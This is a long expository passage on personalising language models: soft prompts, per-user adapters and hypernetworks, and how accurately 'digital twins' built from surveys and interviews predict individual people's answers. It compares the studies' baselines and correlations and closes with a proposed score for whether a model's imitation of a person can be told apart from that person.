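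Language models turn each token into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is one or more such lists that training adjusts directly, so they needn't correspond to any real word. The model's own weights stay frozen. A soft prompt is the closest equivalent to a chess player's style vector, and it can likewise use what was learned from other people. *Premier* (2026), which generates images to suit a user's taste, represents a new user as a mixture of existing users' vectors and learns only the proportions.

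An adapter trained for one person changes the model's calculations in many layers. In the usual method, described in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), the developer first trains the model on the task using records from many people, then trains an adapter on one person's history, with each past record as one example. Earlier work cited in the paper found that longer histories give larger benefits.

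A hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network, can skip the second stage by turning a person's history or profile into an adapter without any training on that person. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents one called Profile-to-PEFT, which takes 0.57 seconds per person, compared with about 20 seconds to train an adapter. The hypernetwork in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) needs at most eight examples from a new person, but it first had to be trained on data from roughly 10,000 to 15,000 other people for each task.

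### One record by two routes

Suppose Anna has written 200 product reviews, each with a star rating, and a developer wants a model to predict the rating for her next review. This is one of the tasks in LaMP, a widely used set of tests for personalised language models.

If the developer uses a prompt with retrieval, the system keeps the 200 reviews as text. When the new review arrives, the system finds the two most similar old ones and writes a prompt containing them, their ratings and the new review. The model then assigns a probability to each rating from one to five. The model retains nothing about Anna afterwards, so the system has to repeat these steps for the next question.

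If the developer uses an adapter, a training program fits it to the 200 reviews by behavioural cloning, with Anna's ratings as the recorded actions. With the adapter attached, the model can then predict her rating from a new review without reading her old ones. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) tested personal adapters with 4.19 million weights each, attached to a model with about 7 billion. An adapter of that size takes up about 8.4 megabytes.

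| | Prompt with retrieval | Personal adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Stored for Anna | The text of 200 reviews | 4.19 million weights |
| Computed once | An index for searching the reviews | Training on all the reviews |
| Computed for each question | A search, then a pass over the old and new reviews | A pass over the new review |
| Removing one old review | Delete it | Train the adapter again |

In Tan and colleagues' tests, answering a question took 36 milliseconds with a personal adapter, 45 with retrieval, and 462 with the person's full history in the prompt.

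### Why a short profile can beat the full transcript

Two 2026 studies by the same three researchers at the University of Chicago compared full survey transcripts with shorter profiles. Both used Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 people each answered about 500 questions.

In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) predicted whether people would buy a product at a given price. They had a language model read some of the purchase questions and suggest six traits that might matter. For each trait, they gathered the relevant survey answers and checked whether adding those answers improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products. The two traits that passed were restraint in spending, based on four survey answers, and a liking for distinctive brands, based on three. The system then chose a written rule for applying the two traits.

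The final prompt contained these seven answers and the rule, but not the rest of the transcript. Deng and colleagues tested it on 30 other people and 20 other products, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano. The participants had answered the purchase questions in two survey waves, and gave the same answer both times in 85.0% of cases.

| What the model read | Accuracy, first wave | Accuracy, second wave |
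|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| Seven answers and the rule | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| Answers for two traits that had failed the check, and a rule | 57.1% | 55.8% |

One of the test products was a packet of Great Value chicken wings for $12.98. One participant's answers showed a strong dislike of mainstream brands, which counted against buying the wings under the rule. The answers also gave conflicting evidence about spending, so that trait had no effect. The model correctly predicted that this person wouldn't buy the wings, whereas it had predicted a purchase when given the full transcript.

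The transcript contained the same seven answers, but the model had to find them among hundreds of others and work out what they implied about chicken wings. Irrelevant answers can also mislead it. A good profile already has the relevant information picked out. A short profile isn't enough by itself, since the one built on the two failed traits did no better than the transcript.

Besides being shorter, the short prompt had the advantage of information that the transcript lacks, because its traits and rule came from 400 purchase decisions by other people. A more capable model may need less help. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 60.5% and 60.8% with full transcripts, which is not significantly different from the small model's results with the short prompt.

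It is unclear how much of the improvement depends on knowing the individual. Deng and colleagues also trained decision trees, which predict by asking a short series of yes-or-no questions, on the same 400 decisions. A tree given the seven answers and 14 facts about each product was right 65.8% of the time in the second wave, more often than the language model. Its accuracy stayed the same when the researchers randomly reassigned the answers among the participants, so it came entirely from the product facts. The accuracy of a tree given a score for each trait fell from 68.5% to 65.2% after the same reassignment, so that tree did use personal information. There is no such reassignment test for the language model.

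In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) used one format for all 17 of the dataset's prediction tasks. A language model divided each transcript into background (who the person is and what they know and believe), decision procedure (how they reason) and evaluation (what they value). For 100 people, using this profile instead of the full transcript raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points with GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 with the larger GPT-5.4 mini.

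Ye and colleagues then tested which feature of the profile was responsible. They had the same language model write an unstructured profile of the same length for each person. With nano, the structured profile did 1.05 points better than the unstructured one, but the 0.57-point difference with mini could be due to chance. Neither removing the section headings nor letting the profile-writer draw bolder inferences made a detectable difference.

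The content mattered more. Adding the evaluation section to the other two raised accuracy by 1.44 points with nano and 1.22 with mini, but adding the decision procedure gave no significant overall gain. How people reason may still matter, even though describing it in writing hardly helped these models.

Nearly all the benefit of the evaluation section came from purchase questions like those in the other study, unsurprisingly, since the section includes what people had said they would pay for other things. Purchases make up a third of the scored items but only one of the 17 tasks. When Ye and colleagues gave every task equal weight, the only overall gain that remained significant was mini's improvement over the transcript. Deng and colleagues also tried nine traits on questions about cognitive biases, and none did detectably better than a prompt with no personal information. The evidence that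 short profiles help therefore comes mostly from purchase questions.

### Predicting choices with adapters

Sui and colleagues compared several methods on LaMP tasks, using people who had not contributed to the shared training. In three of the tasks, the model has to make a choice: which tag a user gave a film, which category a news article belongs to, or how many stars a reviewer gave.

| Method | Film tags | News categories | Average error in stars |
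|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task, no personal data | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 |
| Retrieval | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 52.1% | 80.4% | 0.215 |
| Personal adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 |

These tests of imitation are easier than they seem. In the star-rating task, the model predicts the rating after reading the person's review, so it is partly recognising an opinion the person has already expressed.

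Sui and colleagues' own method, LINEUP, builds on their finding that personal adapters have a lot in common. They took 32 directions of change from some people's adapters, 0.8% of the number available, and found that these accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other people's adapters. LINEUP learns a stock of 32 small adapters from everyone, much like the shared stock in Omi and colleagues' chess model. For each question, it picks four of them based on the question and the person's history. It then fits only eight numbers to the individual.

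LINEUP gets most of its information about a person when it uses their history to select shared adapters, and only a small part is in the eight numbers. Fitting those numbers to the history, rather than using an initial estimate, raised film-tag accuracy from 63.9% to 64.5%. When Sui and colleagues left the numbers out, restricting the choice of adapters to a random subset for each person lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 49.7%.

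The ranking of the methods is not settled, and each paper reports that its own method is best overall. In Tan and colleagues' tests, which used a different base model, Profile-to-PEFT had higher average accuracy than personal adapters on classification tasks (58.0% versus 56.8%) but a larger error on star ratings.

Some of the hypernetwork's gain may also not depend on whose profile it is given. On people unlike those in its training data, Profile-to-PEFT averaged 58.1% on classification, compared with 53.2% for the unadapted model. Shuffling the profiles lowered its accuracy to 53.5%, but a variant labelled "random user profile" still scored 57.0%. If that means a profile taken from someone else, most of the gain came from having a plausible profile, even when it belonged to the wrong person.

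### How accuracy grows with examples

A few choices can be informative when the model has already learned how people differ. *P-GenRM* (2026) predicts which of two chatbot responses a person will prefer, using earlier preferences as evidence:

| Earlier preferences per person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% |

The margins are about two points, so the jump at three is clear, but four results are too few to show whether accuracy has stopped rising. Adding 50 prototypes, which represent groups of similar users, raised accuracy from 72.7% to 74.3%.

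LINEUP also improved quickly. It categorised 80.6% of news articles correctly with one past record per person and 82.2% with full histories. Personal adapters scored 79.3% with one record and 80.1% with full histories. The model trained without personal data had already reached 78.3%, so there was little left to gain.

Listing a person's choices in a prompt often works poorly. In *FaST* (2025), a language model given all of a person's training examples predicted their preferences at close to chance. A method that learned how much each person cared about a fixed set of features did much better, and on one dataset it stayed accurate with as few as 16 examples. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) tested methods on 20 new users, using up to eight choices from each. Methods that reused earlier users' choices predicted better than GPT-5.2 with examples in its prompt.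 Training can improve a model's use of such examples. In *FSPO* (2025), a model trained this way on many users improved when it saw more of a user's preferences.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, explain how a person can be represented by a few weights. A network learns features $\phi_i$ of responses from many people's choices. A new person $h$ then needs only a weight $w_{h,i}$ for each feature, and the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

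$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_i w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The probability that the person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the score of $y$ minus the score of $y'$. If Anna's weights give one response a score of 1.5 and another 0.5, the predicted probability that she chooses the first is 73%. The model can predict which response Anna would choose, but it can't write one.

Barreto and colleagues also show why the shared features should come from many people. They derive a limit on how far a model's average loss on its training data can differ from its loss on the whole population. When there are many people, the limit is roughly proportional to

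$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}$$

where $m$ is the number of people, $n$ the number of examples from each, $W$ the variation in loss within a person's examples and $B$ the variation between people. More examples per person reduce only the first term in the brackets, whereas more people reduce both. Suppose $W$ is 0.08, $B$ is 0.02 and the budget is 10,000 examples. The expression is 0.0144 for 100 people with 100 examples each, but 0.0032 for 10,000 people with one each. Tan and colleagues found that variety matters too, since adding more kinds of people to the training data helped Profile-to-PEFT while adding more people of the same kinds hardly did.

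### Imitating prose

The LaMP tasks that Sui and colleagues tested include writing headlines, paper titles and tweets. The usual score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words the model's text shares with what the person wrote. A model trained only on the task scored 0.186 for headlines and 0.477 for titles. A personal adapter raised these scores to 0.216 and 0.535, and LINEUP reached 0.222 and 0.564.

Augenstein and colleagues tested whether such gains depend on using the right person's writing. On Amazon reviews, their hypernetwork scored 34.1 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 with the right person's examples, 33.1 with no personal data, and 31.9 with another person's examples. They warn that the hypernetwork relies on new users resembling earlier ones, so it would serve an unusual new user poorly.

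Tang and colleagues adapted Maia4All to prose using books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They chose 100 authors with a lot of text as prototypes and added a new token for each to the vocabulary of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They trained these tokens' vectors and one shared adapter together. They treated each new author like a new chess player, mixing the vectors of the two most similar prototypes and fitting the result to 1,000 to 3,000 tokens of the new author's text.

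They tested 30 new authors and compared the method with fitting a vector to the original model. With 2,000 tokens from each author, the loss (the average negative log-probability of the author's next token) fell for 22 authors and rose for eight. The average fell from about 2.772 to 2.757, so the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 1.5%.

Even this small gain may not be specific to each author, because the shared adapter was trained on many books and could have improved predictions of literary prose in general. Tang and colleagues also selected authors whom the original model predicted poorly, which left more room for improvement. Some matches look sensible, such as two adventure writers matched with Robert Louis Stevenson and Anthony Hope. Ray Bradbury was matched with Emerson Hough, who wrote Westerns, and the Swedish playwright August Strindberg, yet the loss fell for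 him too.

Lower loss doesn't show that a model shares an author's judgement. The loss counts every token equally, and most tokens reflect grammar, subject matter and favourite phrases. Suppose Anna writes a 50-token e-mail turning down an invitation, and only one token, "can't", expresses her decision. A personal model raises the probability of each other token from 0.20 to 0.22 but lowers that of "can't" from 0.60 to 0.20. Its average loss falls from 1.59 to 1.52, nearly five times the improvement in the Gutenberg test, even though it is much worse at predicting her decision.

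Loss isn't even a reliable guide to similar wording. In one of Augenstein and colleagues' tests on Reddit posts, putting a person's examples in the prompt lowered the loss for 99% of users but improved ROUGE-1 for only 3%. The hypernetwork lowered the loss for 19% and improved ROUGE-1 for 79%. Tang and colleagues call loss a proxy for style and suggest comparing linguistic features or asking human experts. Those methods would test style better, but a test of judgement would have to check the model against decisions by the author that it had not seen.

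## How well do language models predict a particular person's answers and decisions?

Researchers usually test a digital twin by withholding some of a person's answers, having the model predict them, and counting how often it is right. This accuracy means little by itself. If nine in ten people own a mobile phone, a model that predicts that everyone owns one will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about the individuals.

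### What to compare a twin with

The lowest benchmark for a model's predictions is chance, the accuracy of random answers. A language model given no information about the person usually does much better than chance, because it has learned how people tend to answer. Adding only demographics, such as age, sex, education and political party, shows how much group membership helps predict that person's answers. The highest benchmark is self-consistency, the rate at which people repeat their answers when researchers ask again, often about two weeks later.

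Normalised accuracy divides the model's accuracy by the person's self-consistency. If a twin is right 72% of the time and people repeat 80% of their own answers, its normalised accuracy is 0.90. That sounds like nine tenths of the way to a perfect likeness. But if random answers are right 60% of the time, guessing has a normalised accuracy of 0.75. It is more informative to ask how far the twin gets from the baseline towards self-consistency:

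$$\frac{\text{twin's accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{self-consistency} - \text{baseline}} = \frac{72 - 60}{80 - 60} = 60\%$$

A model's accuracy can also exceed a person's self-consistency, which is how often they make the same choice twice. If Anna castles in six out of ten similar chess positions, her choices in any two of them will match about 52% of the time, but a model that always predicts castling will be right 60% of the time.

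### Correlation across questions and across people

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Researchers can calculate it for one person and their twin across many questions, or for one question across many people and their twins. In this invented example, three people rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7, and every twin gives the average answer.

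| | "I try to be polite" | "I enjoy parties" | "I often gamble" | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Ben | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Each person's twin | 6 | 4 | 2 | |
| Correlation across people | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The twins correlate almost perfectly with each person across questions, because all three people agree more with the statement about politeness than with the one about gambling. But nobody could use the twins to find out which of the three likes parties most. All the twins give the same answer to each question, so there is no correlation across people. (Strictly, it is undefined, but researchers often count it as 0.)

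Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. For answers on a scale, researchers often give partial credit by dividing the size of the error by the scale's range and subtracting the result from 1. The twins in the example are off by two thirds of a point on average, on a scale with a range of six points, so their accuracy is 89%.

### Two favourable studies

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 US adults, questioning each person for nearly two and a half hours across four waves. They put most of a person's answers into a prompt and had the model GPT-4.1 mini predict that person's answers to 88 other questions. Forty of these asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price, and the rest came from 16 experiments on biases in judgement. Participants answered the same 88 questions again in the final wave.

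The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, with partial credit, and the participants' self-consistency was 81.7%. Dividing the first by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.88. Random answers scored 59.2%, or 0.72 when normalised, so the twins covered 56% of the distance from chance to self-consistency. Toubia and colleagues didn't test the model with demographics alone or with no personal data, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain over chance comes from information about the person. They tried more than a dozen ways of building the twins, including fine-tuning, which scored 69.6%, but none did much better than 71.7%.

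In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey on topics such as politics, religion and family. They also completed a personality questionnaire, played five economic games and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

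In the latest version of the study, the model Claude Opus 5.5 predicted answers to 150 of the survey's questions. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the person's answer exactly.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 |
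| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites normalised accuracies of 0.86 on the General Social Survey and 0.66 on economic games for an earlier version, which used the older model GPT-4o. The 0.86 figure is widely repeated.

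Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, while predictions based on the full record closed two thirds of the gap between that guess and participants' consistency with their own earlier answers. This is good evidence that the interviews and surveys gave the model information about individuals. Much of the benefit came from facts that a careful human reader could also have used. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

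The model was nearly as accurate without the full interview. Removing a random 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered it only to 68.7%, so the content mattered far more than the person's way of speaking.

The results were very different for the economic games, in which participants made choices that affected how much real money they and other people received, such as how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, so the two-hour interviews about participants' lives did not improve the predictions. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on the second occasion. Five games are a small sample of human decisions, but they are the only part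 of the study in which the predicted choices had real financial consequences.

Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. The researchers, most of them at Columbia University, invited the original participants to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The researchers had preregistered the studies, recording what they would measure before collecting the data. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article, interest in applying for a job and attitudes to hiring algorithms.

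GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, with three different levels of information about that person. Peng and colleagues also scored random answers, which needed no language model:

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model, no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model, 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
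| Language model, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins beat random answers by 0.119. The model gained 0.105 of this without any personal data, so personal data added only 0.014, or about 12% of the total. Nearly all of that 0.014 came from demographics. The remaining 0.002 came from hundreds of questions about personality, reasoning and preferences, and is small enough to be due to chance.

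The twins look better when measured by correlation. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for, so the twins' correlation of 0.197 corresponds to about 4% of the differences between people, compared with 2% for demographics. If answers followed a bell curve, twins with this correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures may still overstate how well the twins predict individuals. The model with no personal data had a correlation of 0.080 because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the same differences could have raised the full twins' correlation.

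These are averages, and some outcomes were much more predictable. When participants rated how little control they felt they had, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen, using the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. Whether their twins answer 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, each twin is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

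The low scores could mean that the language model used the 500 answers badly, or that the answers contained little relevant information. To find out, Peng and colleagues trained a separate conventional statistical model for each new outcome, using other participants' answers to the same question. Even when trained on 650 people, these models achieved correlations below 0.29, which means they explained at most about 8% of the variation. A large part of the reason for the low scores was therefore that the 500 answers contained little relevant information.

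Without using any answers to the new question, the twins matched the correlation of a statistical model trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of one trained on about 75. They could therefore be useful when no one has answered a question yet. The comparison doesn't include how consistently participants would answer the new questions if asked again, so it can't show how much of the remaining variation was predictable.

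### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors. They hadn't preregistered this search, but several of the patterns also appear in other work.

One pattern, called insufficient individuation, is that the twins are too alike. Their answers varied less than the participants' in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins differed by 0.175 on average from the model with no personal data, and by 0.252 from the people they represented. This is a serious fault in a simulated population, but it is weaker evidence that the twins are bad at predicting individuals. When a record explains only a small part of a person's answer, the best prediction is close to the average, just as shrinkage pulls an uncertain estimate of Anna's habits towards those of other players. Good predictions would therefore also vary less than real answers.

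The twins' responses also reflected stereotypes. In a study of fees and surcharges, for example, the twins of liberal participants supported regulation more strongly than the participants did. The twins' responses differed by only 0.132 from those of twins given demographics alone, so the hundreds of other answers had relatively little effect.

Peng and colleagues use the term representation bias for differences in accuracy between groups. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The twins' answers also showed ideological biases. They agreed more often than the participants' answers that people are fair and trustworthy, and they expressed more willingness to pay taxes for better healthcare, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising.

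The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly even when the participants didn't, and they made fewer reasoning errors. Toubia and colleagues had already found examples of this, including a scenario in which a vaccine carries a 5% risk of death but prevents a disease with a 10% risk. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins.

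A twin may also reproduce a famous bias because the model's training data described it. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option is already selected. Participants showed it when choosing an energy plan but not when deciding on organ donation. The twins showed it only for organ donation, probably because the training data included a well-known experiment on that decision.

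Park and colleagues repeated several of these tests on their own participants and got more encouraging results. Twins given only demographics matched the answers of a model with no personal data 75% of the time, but matched the real person's answers only 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys matched the model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The spread of the twins' answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the participants' spread, and the gaps in accuracy between education and income groups became no larger than the gaps in how consistent those groups' own answers were.

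In the economic games, the twins were too rational, and the extra data didn't change this. In the five experiments, which compared people's reactions to different versions of a situation, twins given only demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Adding interviews and surveys only reduced this to 4.9.

### Newer models and fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. None had a higher correlation than ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which had a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Centaur, an existing model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did worse than GPT.

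In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the original Twin-2K-500 test with six other models, including the more recent DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so the best only matched GPT-4.1 mini. The models differed more in how well they reproduced average human biases. Gemma 4 reproduced 5 of 16 known effects, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 11.

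Zhang and Ma also used surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether twins' predictions reflect changing events. Adding the date or a description of events at the time to the prompt hardly changed the models' accuracy. A twin based on an old record may therefore fail to predict a change of opinion even when the prompt mentions the events that caused it.

Fine-tuning helped much more when the training data included the same questions that the model was tested on. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-27B on some participants' records and their answers to those questions. Its accuracy on the General Social Survey for other participants rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The gain also depended on the detailed records, since fine-tuning with demographics alone gave only 62.2%. A conventional method based on decision trees reached 72.6% using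 survey answers and demographics.

None of these approaches predicted individual people's choices in the economic games well. The fine-tuned model had a slightly lower average error, 0.24, but it did this by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

### Why the results differ so much

Some of the disagreement comes from how the scores are calculated. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues calculate correlations across questions for each participant, whereas the mega-study uses correlations across people. The difference matters for the personality results. Twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' scores on the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits, yet their average error was 0.65 points on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as if they had predicted the sample average for everyone. Interviews and surveys raised the correlation to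 0.86 and cut the error to 0.47, but the 0.86 can't be compared with the mega-study's 0.197.

Zhang and Ma calculated correlations across people and across questions for the same Twin-2K-500 tasks. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce. Correlations across questions were medium to large.

Both teams also measured how much of their twins' accuracy came from information beyond demographics. On the General Social Survey, twins with the full record beat chance by 37.8 percentage points, and about a third of that gain (12.4 points) came from such information. In the mega-study, the equivalent share was less than 2%.

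A more important reason is probably how closely the new questions resemble the record. Someone's life story and political opinions are much more useful for predicting their answers to other questions on politics, religion and work than for predicting whether they will share a particular headline or how they will react to a new experiment. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for duplicates and removed 27 survey questions, so the model couldn't copy answers to the same question. The remaining survey questions could still be closely related to the interview questions.

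Kinzinger and Hartmann's results fit this explanation. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They randomly set aside 183 questions for testing and gave three open models up to 766 of each person's other answers. The best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the mega-study's, and corresponds to 35% of the variation.

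Because the questions were split at random, most test questions were closely related to questions in the record. Questions about migration, housing, employment and income made up about two thirds of the test, and only 3.8% of the questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. A model that reads about someone's job, home and household can often work out other facts about their circumstances. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German panel contains more individual information per question than Twin-2K-500. That may also be true, but their test doesn't show that the twins would predict answers on an unrelated topic equally well.

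In the German study, a larger record also improved accuracy when the questions were related. With the model Qwen 3 answering directly from the raw questions and answers, accuracy was about 65% with no personal data, 70.6% with demographics and 76.2% with the full record. Choosing the questions on which people differed most worked no better than choosing the same number at random. The gains were largest where the model's default answer was often wrong. Compared with demographics, the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and 2.2 points on the easiest third.

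The relevance of the answers a model is given can matter more than their number. When Zhang and Ma had models answer a Big Five questionnaire, the models did nearly as well with only the answers most relevant to personality as with all the answers.

Personal writing is a less direct source of evidence. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The posts didn't consistently improve on predictions made without them, and longer samples of writing didn't reliably reduce the error. The models did worst on people with very high or very low scores, whom a generic answer fits least. When given a person's actual trait scores, GPT-4 could turn at least some of them into fitting answers, so its main difficulty was probably judging personality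 from posts. The study also tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and newer models may do better.

### Accurate averages from inaccurate individuals

A group of twins can reproduce a human average even if each twin imitates its own person poorly. In the table of invented answers, the twins have the right average for every question. Researchers who want to replace some of their human participants with twins need more than a correct average, because the twins' answers have to provide information about the particular people they replace.

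Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used twelve of the Twin-2K-500 experiments to test whether people who answered above or below the average had digital twins that did the same. Each experiment compared two versions of a question, so the researchers compared answers with the average for the same version. The median correlation was only 0.028.

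In one experiment, people chose between a safe and a risky option, described in terms of either gains or losses. The wording shifted human answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But the correlation between people's answers and those of their own twins was 0.003. In another experiment, that correlation was 0.260, the highest of the twelve experiments, although the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

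Wang and colleagues use an established statistical method to work out how many participants twins could replace. It estimates the twins' average error from the real participants and corrects for it. Suppose a study needs $N_0$ people and has recruited only $n$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between people and their twins, the twins can make up for the missing participants only if

$$\rho^2 > 1 - \frac{n}{N_0}$$

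If a study has 10% fewer participants than it needs, twins can make up the shortfall only if the correlation between their answers and people's answers is above 0.316, no matter how many twins are used. None of the twelve experiments reached that level. With a correlation of 0.260, twins could replace at most about 7% of the participants.

The researchers also tried an easier case, a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where a person's own party is clearly relevant. GPT-5.4 did best of six models, with an average correlation of 0.222. Longer descriptions of each person sometimes brought the models' averages closer to the human results and sometimes moved them further away.

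In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them complete nine other psychological questionnaires. The correlations between the questionnaires closely resembled those in the human data. A model can achieve this if it has learned which traits tend to go together, even if many of its answers for particular people are wrong.

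### Many kinds of answer, or many decisions of one kind

A digital twin can have about as much data to learn from as a chess model. Twenty games contain about 800 decisions, and each participant in Twin-2K-500 answered about 500 questions. However, the chess model learns from the same kind of decision that it has to predict, while the survey answers are spread over dozens of topics. The survey's 279 personality questions measure 26 characteristics, with only about eleven questions for each, and a new question may depend on none of those characteristics.

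Chess records can also grow much larger than survey records. A player with 2,500 games has made about 100,000 decisions. Answering that many survey questions would take about 400 hours at the pace of the Twin-2K-500 participants.

Chess models also have the advantage of learning from millions of other people's decisions in the same kind of situation, while a language model working from a prompt has usually had no such training on the question it is asked. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model probably did so well because it could learn from other participants how a person's background relates to each answer. Maia4All similarly learns from prototype players before fitting a vector to a new player.

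Personal data has improved predictions of survey answers more than predictions of individual chess moves. Twenty games improved move prediction by less than two percentage points over a model that already used the player's rating, while interviews and surveys improved predictions on the General Social Survey by twelve points over demographics. A person's religion or politics affects many of their survey answers, whereas a chess move depends mostly on the position. Chess is still a more reliable test, because researchers can measure even a small gain over thousands of similar decisions.

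Like chess players, judges and doctors make the same kind of decision many times and leave records of it. These survey studies tested members of the public, and most of their answers had no serious consequences. The studies' results are therefore a poor guide to how well a model could predict a particular judge's votes or doctor's treatment choices.

A test on professionals would need the same baselines. If a judge grants 70% of applications, a model that always predicts "granted" is right 70% of the time. If a model of judges in general reads the case files and is right 80% of the time, and a model of this judge is right 82% of the time, only the last two percentage points come from modeling this particular judge. The researchers would also have to train the model on earlier cases and test it on later ones, in case the judge's approach or the law had changed.

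A judge's self-consistency would be harder to measure than a survey respondent's, because the judge might recognise a repeated case. Researchers could use pairs of very similar cases instead, but then they would have to decide which differences mattered. They would also do well to rely more on past decisions than on interviews about the judge's values, because interviews did little to help predict the choices people made with real money.

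## Can a model pass for the person it imitates?

Researchers score a digital twin by comparing its answers with the real person's, which they already have. Someone who receives a message from a model of Anna has no such answers and can only judge whether the message seems like her. A model can fool one judge and fail with others, because they have different information about her. A stranger knows almost nothing, a friend knows how she writes and what the two of them did last summer, and a program might have thousands of her old messages to compare with the new one.

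Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, proposes a score that depends on the judge. Suppose a judge meets either the real person or the copy, each half the time, and says which it was. If the judge is right with probability $q$, the copy's indiscernibility is

$$I = 1 - |2q - 1|$$

The score is 1 if the judge is right half the time, as with coin tosses, and 0 if the judge is always right. It is also 0 if the judge is always wrong, because someone who reliably mixes up two things can still tell them apart. The same copy would score differently depending on whether the judge was a stranger, a colleague or a spouse, so saying that a model "passes" means little without saying who judged it and for how long.

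### Strangers

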